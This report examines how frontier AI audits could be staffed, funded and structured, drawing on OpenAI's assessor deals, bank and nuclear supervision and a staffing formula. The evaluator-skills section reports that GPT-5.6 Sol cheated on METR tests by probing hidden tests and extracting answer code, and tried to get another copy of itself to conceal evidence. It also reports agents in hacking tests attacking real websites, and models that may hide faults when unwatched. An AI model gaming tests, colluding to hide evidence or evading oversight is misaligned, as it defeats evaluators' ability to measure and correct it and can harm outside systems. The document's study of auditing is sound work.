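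| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved; no public results on models used only internally |
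| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", not further defined; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

Apollo's engagement is described in the most detail. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

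Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives readers some warning, but if Apollo learns of a problem only in an interview, it may be unable to tell them what the problem is.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Goodfire's work looks closer to a technical service for OpenAI than to an assessment of it, as Mowshowitz also observed. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

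### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Other critics shared Mowshowitz's view that these terms fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had pledged in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, a former METR employee who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them.

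Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and concluded that the assessments were not truly independent. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the core of the Illinois audit, so OpenAI will still need someone to do it in 2028.

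OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

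The critics have the better case on the pledge. The lack of a standard doesn't excuse the shortfall, because "employee-like" has a plain meaning and Anthropic had put much of it into practice a month earlier. But the pledge is a high bar. The Apollo and METR engagements look better when judged as short pilots on defined questions, since they give people outside OpenAI evidence they didn't have before.

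A dispute over three dismissals made the terms harder to trust. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him orally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI did not say what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any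 intellectual property and said the reasons given for the firings were a pretext.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It had also told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

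Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers' account of the reasons rests largely on conversations. The effect on an assessment may be much the same either way, because an employee who saw the company's contact with METR lose his job, and doesn't know exactly what the contact did, has good reason to say little to the next assessor. All three researchers later described the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise".

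### Access, talent or money

A few years ago, evaluators were limited more by access than by capacity. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that METR seemed to have had no special access to models since it tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. In an online exchange that year, an Anthropic employee wrote that no third party he knew of could perform a proper audit. METR replied that it was somewhat short of capacity and could not promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice. It still thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information held the work back more than its own capacity or expertise did.

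In the summer of 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and that a shortage of talented people was now holding it back. A Chinese-language summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that she would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said there that he would be very happy if the field's workforce grew tenfold. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related internal governance questions. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told her that continuous auditing was "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

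Access is still a problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. OpenAI's November terms fit that description. Companies have some reason to be cautious, since every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

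The Hugging Face inquiry ran into both limits. Three researchers, two of them from METR, had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days or more colleagues would have helped them, but a larger budget would have done little within those six days.

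Money still affects recruitment through pay. In her earlier appeal, Barnes said that METR's central constraint was growing its team, and that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. The $71 million has since eased that, and METR's *Careers* describes base salaries as competitive with those at the top laboratories. But METR's president, Chris Painter, said in the same Business Insider report that it cannot offer shares, which can be worth a great deal to an employee of a fast-growing AI company. Part of what evaluators call a talent shortage is therefore a pay gap that salaries alone don't close. Smaller evaluators may not be able to raise comparable sums, so METR may be a poor guide to the rest of the field on this point.

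Most of the people who could do this work are employed by the companies that need auditing. Wang roughly estimated that the 1,386 signatories of a petition on the pace of AI development made up 8–10% of all frontier laboratory employees, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. If 1% of those employees moved to evaluators, that would add 140 to 170 people, or four to five times METR's present staff. Not all would have the right skills, and those who moved would bring ties to their former employers. Evaluators can also hire from outside technical AI safety. Barnes has said that only two or three of METR's employees had worked full-time in that field before they joined, although others who know the staff would put the number higher.

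Painter expects that clear rules, from industry or government, would persuade more laboratory employees to make the move and let the field grow very quickly. No one has tested this, and METR would gain from such rules. But the prediction is plausible, because outsiders often cannot see enough to do the job properly, and a legal right to inspect would remove that reason to stay at a laboratory.

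## Estimating how many staff and firms are needed

The number of evaluators a regime needs depends mostly on whether it wants a yearly audit or a permanent presence inside each developer. The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 would occupy roughly 8 to 27 people across the whole industry, fewer than METR already employs. Two resident teams at each of ten developers would take more than 350. Both figures come from one formula:

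staff = D × k × (m + (a + r × e) / 12) / u

The table defines the inputs and gives three worked cases. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time for a year, and a person-month is a twelfth of that.

| Input | Meaning | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Developers | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| k | Independent teams at each developer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | Permanent monitoring or embedded staff in each team, in FTE | 0 | 6 | 20 |
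| a | Yearly audit of the organisation, in person-months | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| r | Events a year that need a review | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| e | Work on each event, in person-months | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| u | Share of staff time spent on engagements | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Staff** | | **about 23** | **about 367** | **about 2,625** |

All these inputs are illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured them across the industry, but recent engagements give some of them a rough footing.

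### What each term means

D is the number of developers under the regime. Illinois will probably cover five to eight, so six is a cautious starting value. Ten allows for a European or Chinese company, and fifteen would apply if several more developers cross the thresholds.

The next input, k, is the number of teams that each do the whole job separately, so that one can catch what another missed. OpenAI's four assessors count as one team at most, because they examine different questions. A regime can also have a second team repeat only part of the first team's work. If it repeats a quarter, k is 1.25, and the middle case falls from 367 staff to 229.

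The number of permanent staff who watch a developer between audits is m. In the middle case m is six, matching the number of METR employees inside Anthropic. In the low case m is zero and auditors rely on visits.

The best available comparison for the yearly audit, a, is Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI. Six people working for four months comes to 24 person-months, which is the middle value for a. This may be too low for an audit of a whole company, because Apollo is examining only one group of questions. The formula also assumes one such audit a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors assess governance and security in depth every year or every six months, and a second full audit each year would raise the middle case to 433.

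Events (r) are releases, major modifications, large training runs and serious incidents, and each takes e person-months to review. The example developer in the 2028 calendar has five events. Dividing the audit and event work by 12 converts it from person-months to FTE, so it can be added to m.

Finally, u allows for everything staff do besides engagements, such as training, research, administration and waiting for the next job. If a firm had METR's mix of 25 technical and seven operations staff, and its technical staff spent three-quarters of their time on engagements, u would be 0.59. METR's figure is probably lower, because its staff also do research.

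In the middle case, the audit takes 24 person-months and the six events take 36, a total of 60 person-months, or 5 FTE. Six permanent staff bring each team to 11 FTE. At two teams per developer, ten developers have 20 teams, which need 220 FTE of engagement work. Dividing by 0.6 gives 367 staff.

This is a yearly average, but the work will be concentrated in some months. If half of the audit and event work falls between September and December, when the Illinois audits are likely to coincide with other reviews, the 367 staff would spend about 74% of their time on engagements in those months and 53% in the rest of the year. They could probably manage that. A firm that planned for u = 0.8 would need only 275 people on average, but they would have to spend 98% of their time on engagements in the same four months.

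### Why the answers differ so much

The high case needs about 112 times as many staff as the low one because it has 2.5 times as many developers, three times as many teams at each developer, and 15 times as much work for each team.

The next table shows how many staff the middle case would need if one input changed to its low or high value and the others stayed the same.

| Input changed | Staff at its low value | Staff at its high value |
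|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff (m) | 167 | 833 |
| Independent teams (k) | 183 | 550 |
| Developers (D) | 220 | 550 |
| Yearly audit (a) | 333 | 467 |
| Number of events (r) | 333 | 467 |
| Work on each event (e) | 333 | 433 |

The estimate depends most on the number of permanent staff. Even a large error in the assumed length of an audit would change it less. The numbers of permanent staff and independent teams are both policy choices, so legislators and accreditors can decide much of the answer. The number of developers, however, depends on the industry.

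The Illinois audit needs few staff because the law requires no resident auditors, no second team and no outside review of events. With five developers and 12 person-months for each audit, it needs about 8 people. With eight developers and 24 person-months, it needs about 27. On those assumptions, the state can carry out its law with roughly the current number of evaluators, provided that enough of them meet its independence rules and choose to do the work. The shortage begins when a regime also requires auditors to determine what has changed since the last audit.

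### What the three cases would cost

A cost estimate can show whether the assumed hours are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate", with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. They put AAL-3 and AAL-4, which need continuous access, at several million dollars a year.

This table converts the formula's hours into dollars by assuming that each staff member costs $600,000 a year, excluding computing. That fits METR's pay but would be high for a firm that also employs many accountants or junior staff. If staff cost half as much, every figure in the table would halve.

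| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the organisation | $1 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Review of one event | $0.33 million | $0.5 million | $0.83 million |
| Permanent staff of one team | None | $6 million | $20 million |
| Everything one team does | $2.3 million | $11 million | $35 million |
| All teams at one developer | $2.3 million | $22 million | $105 million |
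| Whole regime | $14 million | $220 million | $1.6 billion |

The low case fits the published estimates well. Its yearly audit costs what the paper expects for AAL-2, and the cost of each event review falls in the range for AAL-1. Both sets of figures are guesses, so their agreement is only modest evidence that 12 person-months for an audit and four for a review are not wildly wrong.

The middle case is harder to reconcile with the paper's estimate of "several million" dollars. If that means $3 million to $5 million, it would pay for three to five people working full time on one developer, but the middle case assumes two teams of 11. Either permanent access costs more than the paper's estimate, or the middle case assumes too many staff. Each team in the high case costs about ten times the paper's figure for its most demanding levels.

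Affordability also limits the high case. The smallest company the Illinois Act can cover has revenue just above $500 million. Audits would cost that company about 0.5% of its revenue in the low case, 4.4% in the middle case and 21% in the high case. A regime could reserve its most intensive scrutiny for the largest developers, but the estimate would then need separate values of k and m for each developer.

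By the same arithmetic, the Illinois penalty is weak, because the maximum for a first violation is no more than the likely price of an AAL-2 audit.

### How other industries staff their audits

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in other industries, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to find out how much of the work governments do themselves. They counted the public employees who audit or oversee auditors in each industry, then scaled seven of the nine counts to an American advanced AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

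| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies employ more people where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks are uncertain and where the information is sensitive. They also do more of the work themselves when a few companies dominate the industry. The paper concludes that if these conditions continue to hold for advanced AI, a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU will need hundreds of public audit staff.

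The method cannot give an estimate much more precise than "hundreds". The figure for nuclear cybersecurity is a few dozen staff divided by a market of well under a billion dollars, and the researchers estimated the size of that market by splitting a worldwide total into equal parts. The figure for company accounts counts only two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission who deal with the PCAOB's board and budget. It leaves out the PCAOB's own inspectors and every private accountant, so planners cannot use it to work out how many auditors that industry needs.

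Scaling by revenue also makes the estimate rise as the industry earns more, even if the number of developers and models stays the same. At the aviation ratio of about 29 staff per billion dollars, an AI industry with revenue of $100 billion would need about 2,900 staff. The paper calls its estimate "only a first, simplistic" one and acknowledges that demand for audits may not track industry size. The staffing formula avoids this problem by counting developers and events.

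Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit one new model or major update. The experts gave small numbers for organisational audits. Examining a company's quality management, for example, would take one to three people two to eight weeks. They thought model testing could require many more people. If the risks proved serious, they expected that within one to three years each of four kinds of test would need 10 to 100 people for a month. The four were adversarial testing by specialists, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society.

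All four together come to 40 to 400 person-months per model, compared with the 10 per event allowed in the high case. If two of the six events in the middle case were full tests of this kind, the total would rise from 367 staff to between about 556 and 2,556. Adding up the ends of separate estimates exaggerates the spread, and two teams need not both repeat every test. But the calculation shows that e can become the most important input if "reviewing a release" means testing everything.

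The experts made these forecasts in early 2024, so they cover 2025 to 2027, yet the largest announced teams still have only six members. Either the forecasts were too high, or current tests are much less thorough than the experts thought a dangerous model would require. The paper's main text has a more moderate figure of up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. A dozen auditors working for a month would be 12 person-months, close to the high case.

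### How much of the work governments could do

The formula gives the number of staff but not their employers. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could audit governance and most security, and run standard benchmarks, while a public body checks their work.

The paper argues that each kind of auditor has a characteristic weakness. A public body is usually the most independent but is slow to hire and reassign people. A firm that the developer chooses can expand quickly but has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. The paper gives government the tests where a mistake could harm the public, because independence matters most there. Speed and cost matter more in routine work.

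In the middle case, permanent monitoring accounts for 200 of the 367 staff, event reviews for 100 and yearly audits for 67. A government that took over the event reviews would need about 100 people, which is about the number of technical staff the UK AI Security Institute had in 2025. If it also supplied the permanent monitoring staff, it would need about 300, which agrees with the paper's "hundreds".

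The division need not be permanent. In several of the industries studied, public bodies first did the audits themselves and used what they learned to write clearer guidelines, after which private auditors could take on more of the work. To handle surges in work, the paper suggests that governments keep some spare capacity or sign standing agreements with a pool of accredited experts. Spare capacity lowers u, so it requires more staff on the payroll. A shared pool can cover the same surges with fewer staff, as long as two emergencies don't happen at once.

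### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Banking is the closest precedent for resident teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, had about 620 examiners in its large-bank programme in the mid-2010s, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*. HousingWire's *OCC changes large bank supervision team* counted 15 banks in that programme a few years earlier, which gives about 41 examiners per bank. ICBA's *OCC* (2023), a notice from a trade group for small banks, implies that the agency had about 690 large-bank examiners by 2023, or 46 per bank if the number of banks had stayed the same. The agency had about 1,700 examiners for community banks, which made up most of its roughly 1,800 institutions, or about one examiner per bank.

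The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the US, posts at least two resident inspectors to every operating plant. It kept that minimum when it reduced its other inspections (NRC, 2026). Visiting teams with several specialisms support the residents, according to NRC background material. The agency expected to use about 2,282 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2026 financial year, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). NucNet, a nuclear news service, reported ratings for 95 reactors, which makes about 24 staff per reactor at most. The true figure is lower because the agency also regulates nuclear materials and waste and reviews new designs, and reactor safety takes only about half its budget.

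| Supervised company or site | Staff for each |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer, low case | About 4 |
| Frontier developer, middle case | About 37 |
| Frontier developer, high case | 175 |
| Large US bank | About 41–46 |
| US community bank | About 1 |
| US nuclear reactor | At most 24, for the whole agency |

The middle case resembles the supervision of a large bank, and the high case has no equivalent in either industry. The middle case is therefore a reasonable plan for a regime with resident auditors, and the high case is a ceiling for something like the verification of a treaty. But the comparison shows what other regulators do, which may be more or less than they should. OCC (2008), an annual report for the year of the financial crisis, described teams of resident examiners assigned full time to individual large and midsize banks. Having a large permanent team did not guarantee that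 supervisors would see the danger. Banks also pay private firms to audit their accounts, so examiners provide only part of the outside scrutiny.

Both industries offer examples of how to use scarce specialists. An international review published by the OCC (2013) recommended moving examination teams out of individual banks and into shared offices where practicable, partly so that specialists could work on several banks in turn. The OCC still keeps examiners on site continuously at its largest banks, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. An AI regime could likewise keep generalists at each developer and share experts in fields such as biological weapons. If two of the six residents in each team split their time equally among three developers, the middle case would fall from 367 staff to 322.

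Sharing resident specialists between companies is harder in AI than in banking, because AI developers fear that an outsider will carry secrets to a competitor. Anthropic's agreement with METR restricts its confidential material to six named people there. A specialist could move between rival developers only with their consent or under a law that overrides their refusal. Without either, planners should assume that most resident specialists serve only one company.

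### How a revenue cap limits the number of firms

There can be enough evaluators but too few firms. Regulators in other fields often worry that an auditor will go easy on a client it can't afford to lose. These regulators typically treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Suppose that an audit firm works only for frontier developers, all paying the same fee, and that no client may provide more than 15% of the firm's income. The firm then needs at least seven clients, each providing 14.3%, because with six each would provide 16.7%. Under a 10% cap, it would need at least ten.

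Ten developers with two auditors each have 20 contracts to award. Two firms can each have seven or more of them, but three firms would need 21. At most two such firms can exist, and each would have to audit all ten developers, since a developer can't count the same firm as two independent auditors. No developer could then replace either auditor, because the only other firm already works for it. Rotation needs at least three firms. The same arithmetic for each case gives:

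| Case | Contracts | Most firms under a 15% cap | Fewest firms for rotation | Lowest cap that permits rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | None | 2 | 33.3% |
| Middle | 20 | 2 | 3 | 16.7% |
| High | 45 | 6 | 4 | 9.1% |

The low case is closest to the first years of the Illinois audit. In that case, a specialised firm cannot meet the cap even if every developer is a client. The cap is easier to meet in a larger regime because each developer hires more auditors.

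The table assumes that all clients pay equal fees. Companies with more models, staff and data centres will probably pay more, so the real limits are tighter than the table shows. If a firm has ten clients and the largest pays twice as much as each of the others, that client provides 18% of revenue instead of 10%.

The number of firms also determines how big they must be. Three firms sharing the work in the middle case would need about 122 staff each, more than three times as many as METR has now. Two firms would need about 183 each, and losing one to scandal or bankruptcy would halve the capacity. Smaller specialists could still work as subcontractors to these lead firms.

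### Three ways around the cap

Brundage and colleagues note that a firm can stay below the threshold more easily if it also serves other AI companies or does non-audit work. In the middle case, where a developer pays each team $11 million a year, a firm with six clients that pay equally needs about $7 million in outside revenue, while a firm with a single frontier client needs about $62 million. Large professional firms can easily stay below the threshold, but a new specialist would struggle.

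Outside revenue can also hide an audit team's dependence on one client. A frontier developer might provide a tiny share of a global firm's fees but most of the income of the team that audits it, which would give that team the incentive the cap is meant to remove. A regulator could address this by measuring the share within the audit practice as well as across the firm, but the shortage of clients would then become a problem again.

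A higher cap is simpler. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier auditors may need one because there are so few developers. In the middle case, a cap of 17% would permit three firms, but if a firm with six clients lost one and gained none, each of the remaining five would provide 20% of its income, which is over the cap. A cap of 20% would allow for such a loss and permit up to four firms. The low case needs a cap of at least 34%, and an auditor that expects to lose a third of its income after a harsh report is not very independent. If a regulator accepts such a high figure at the start, it should lower the cap as the number of contracts grows.

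Pooled funding avoids the problem more completely. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. Bank and nuclear regulators already rely on such fees. In 2023 the OCC got 95% of its revenue from assessments, according to ICBA, and fee-based funds make up about 93% of the nuclear regulator's 2026 budget. In both cases the industry pays, but the individual bank or plant does not hire its examiner.

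A pool works best for small regimes that the cap would rule out. If six developers each needed one auditor, two firms could split the work and swap clients every few years, and no developer would decide how much either firm earned. But someone has to run the fund, set fees and defend the choice of auditors, and a voluntary regime cannot make developers pay in.

### How much automation could save

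AI tools could reduce the hours used in every estimate so far. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply m, a and e by (1 − s), where s is the share of work that automation saves. Giving each input its own value of s is more realistic, because a program can repeat a test more easily than it can interview an employee.

If automation halved the audit and event work but not the residents' work, the middle case would fall from 367 staff to 283. Halving only the residents' work would reduce it to 267, and halving everything would reduce it to 183. Automation would have to save about 90% of the work for METR's current 35 people to handle the whole middle case.

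Some saving is likely, because much of an evaluation consists of running many tests and reading long records, and an auditor that builds software to do this for one developer can reuse part of it for the next. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, partly for consistency, and think that automation and spreading start-up costs could reduce fees over time. But they add that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the financial saving even if the regime employed fewer people.

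There is less practical evidence, and it is less encouraging. The AI agents used in the Hugging Face inquiry made errors but allowed a larger investigation. Nobody showed that, with the agents' help, fewer people could have done the same amount of work to the same standard. Checking the agents' output also takes skilled people's time, which is in short supply in this field.

Nuclear regulation shows that inspection workloads can fall sharply for other reasons. Reforms that NRC (2026) announced in March are expected to cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, and in April NRC (2026) approved security inspections that use about half the earlier resources. The agency cited both technological advances and the industry's sustained safety performance for the March changes, and it based the April changes on 25 years of experience. An executive order and an act of Congress had also pushed for leaner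 oversight, so the cuts don't prove that the old inspections were unnecessary. Frontier AI auditors have no comparable record for judging which checks they can safely drop. A 38% cut would bring the middle case down to about 227 staff, but planners have no grounds to expect one in the first few years.

Automation can also create work. The tools that help an auditor review a model faster may help a developer release models more often. If the work on each event halved while the number of events doubled, the middle case would still need 367 people. An auditor that uses a developer's own model to examine that developer also has to consider whether the model's mistakes or deliberate evasions could affect the result.

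A cautious planner would start with s = 0 and revise it from experience. Auditors could have people repeat a random sample of the automated work, then record how many serious problems the tools missed and how many hours the checking took. The regulator could then lower its staffing estimate for tasks, such as comparing logs, where the tools saved time even after counting the hours spent on checking. It could leave the estimate unchanged for interviews and final judgements until there was evidence for those too.

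## Choosing and training the audit team

Person-months are not interchangeable, although the staffing formula treats them as if they were. A team of only engineers may test a model well but never find out that managers ignore the results. An audit of a frontier developer needs at least five skills: evaluation engineering, cybersecurity, AI safety, specialist knowledge of fields such as biology, and audit method.

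Hardly anyone has all five skills. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. They broadly agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. The interviewees preferred a team of specialists to generalists who know a little of each.

Experience in AI assurance is also weak evidence that someone can examine a frontier developer. One interviewee thought that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A regime therefore has to test candidates on the tasks they will do. Nobody has yet shown that people who pass the tests suggested below do better audits.

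### Evaluation engineering: three scores for one model

An evaluation engineer builds the test environment, draws out the model's full ability, analyses the results and reads the transcripts of what the model wrote and did. Reading them can completely change the result, as METR (2026) found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

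The evaluator then has to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. The table shows how three scoring rules treat this example and how they affected the real estimate.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
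|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempt out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheated runs as failures shows how well the model works within the rules, but understates its ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes shows how often it gets a passing score by any means. Leaving them out is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, which is doubtful.

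Leaving out the cheated attempts also discards scarce data. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its suite in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Without those attempts, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally counts cheats as failures, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

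A competent evaluator would do much the same. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering the questions, measures and success criteria before the results are known. An auditor who picks the scoring rule afterwards could report almost any ability between 11 and 270 hours.

An accreditor could test this skill with 100 transcripts in which experts have marked the cheating, including some cases on which they disagree. The candidate would classify each attempt, calculate the result under every scoring rule and write a one-page conclusion. The examiner would count missed cases of cheating and false accusations, and check that the candidate explains how much the result depends on the scoring rule. A second exercise could test whether the candidate can draw out a model's ability. The examiner would supply a capable model with poor instructions and a broken tool, then measure how much of its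 known performance the candidate recovers. A candidate who reports that the model lacks the ability without checking the tool would fail.

### Containing a dangerous test

Evaluators also have to keep the model inside the test environment. In 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The evaluations were misconfigured, so the models could reach outside systems, and the people in charge did not stop them in time.

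In these cases, the people running the tests failed to contain and oversee the models properly. A test of hacking ability encourages a model to break into systems, so the evaluator has to assume the model will try to break into any it can reach. Instructions to stay within bounds are useful, but the evaluator also needs a barrier that keeps the model in.

Before the model starts, a competent evaluator runs a harmless program to confirm that nothing can leave the test environment. They remove any working passwords for real systems and limit how long the test can run. They appoint someone to watch the test who can stop it without asking permission, and they decide in advance how to warn any outsider the model might affect.

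An examiner could test whether candidates can keep a model contained by giving them a test environment with several planted faults and counting how many they find before starting the test. In a later drill, an alarm would go off at a point when stopping the test would lose a week's results. A candidate who let the test continue while investigating would fail, even if the alarm turned out to be false. Auditors need the same skill to inspect a developer's own tests, because a model could escape from those too.

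### Protecting the weights and testing hacking ability

Cybersecurity involves two jobs that will usually need different people. One is to find out whether a thief could take the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. A competent security auditor finds every copy of the weights, works out who can read each one and checks the logs to see who has. An examiner could test this by building a mock company network with a known number of copies, including one in a forgotten backup. Candidates who never look for the backup would fail, even if they test the public product thoroughly.

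The other job is to test how well the model itself can hack. This takes someone who has found security flaws professionally and can tell whether a model discovered a flaw or repeated a published answer. The examiner could ask the candidate to rerun an evaluation with a known result and explain any difference between the two results.

Security expertise is the easiest to hire, because many firms already offer penetration testing, in which they are paid to attack a client's systems. But those testers may not know about threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results of any separate security assessment and check that neither team has left such threats to the other.

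### Judging an argument that a model is safe

The AI safety researcher examines the developer's reasoning. That reasoning usually starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could occur. The developer may then present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Part of that argument concerns alignment, or whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended.

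A competent researcher can find the assumption a conclusion depends on and say what evidence would overturn it. METR did this when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. To test for this skill, an examiner could take an unpublished safety case, remove a step or replace one piece of evidence with a weaker one, and ask the candidate what is wrong. Someone who only checks that every expected section is present would miss the flaw.

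A model's good behaviour can be harder to interpret than its bad behaviour. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the misconduct and so would probably notice worse tendencies too. By the same reasoning, a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether such a model behaves better or just hides its faults, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

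Researchers differ on how much tests can still reveal. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. These views are compatible because Mallen was describing current models and Selsam a trend. A safety researcher on an audit team should be able to explain which of the developer's claims would still hold if Selsam is right.

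### Biology and other specialist fields

An engineer can run a set of biology questions, but judging the answers takes a biosecurity specialist, who can tell whether a model gives meaningful help beyond what a textbook offers and whether an answer that sounds expert would work in practice. To test this skill, the examiner could ask candidates to grade model answers that a panel of recognised experts has already graded. Some candidates will fail by raising the alarm over fluent nonsense, and others by dismissing real help because it contains small errors. The exercise needs tight security because the questions and model answers can be sensitive.

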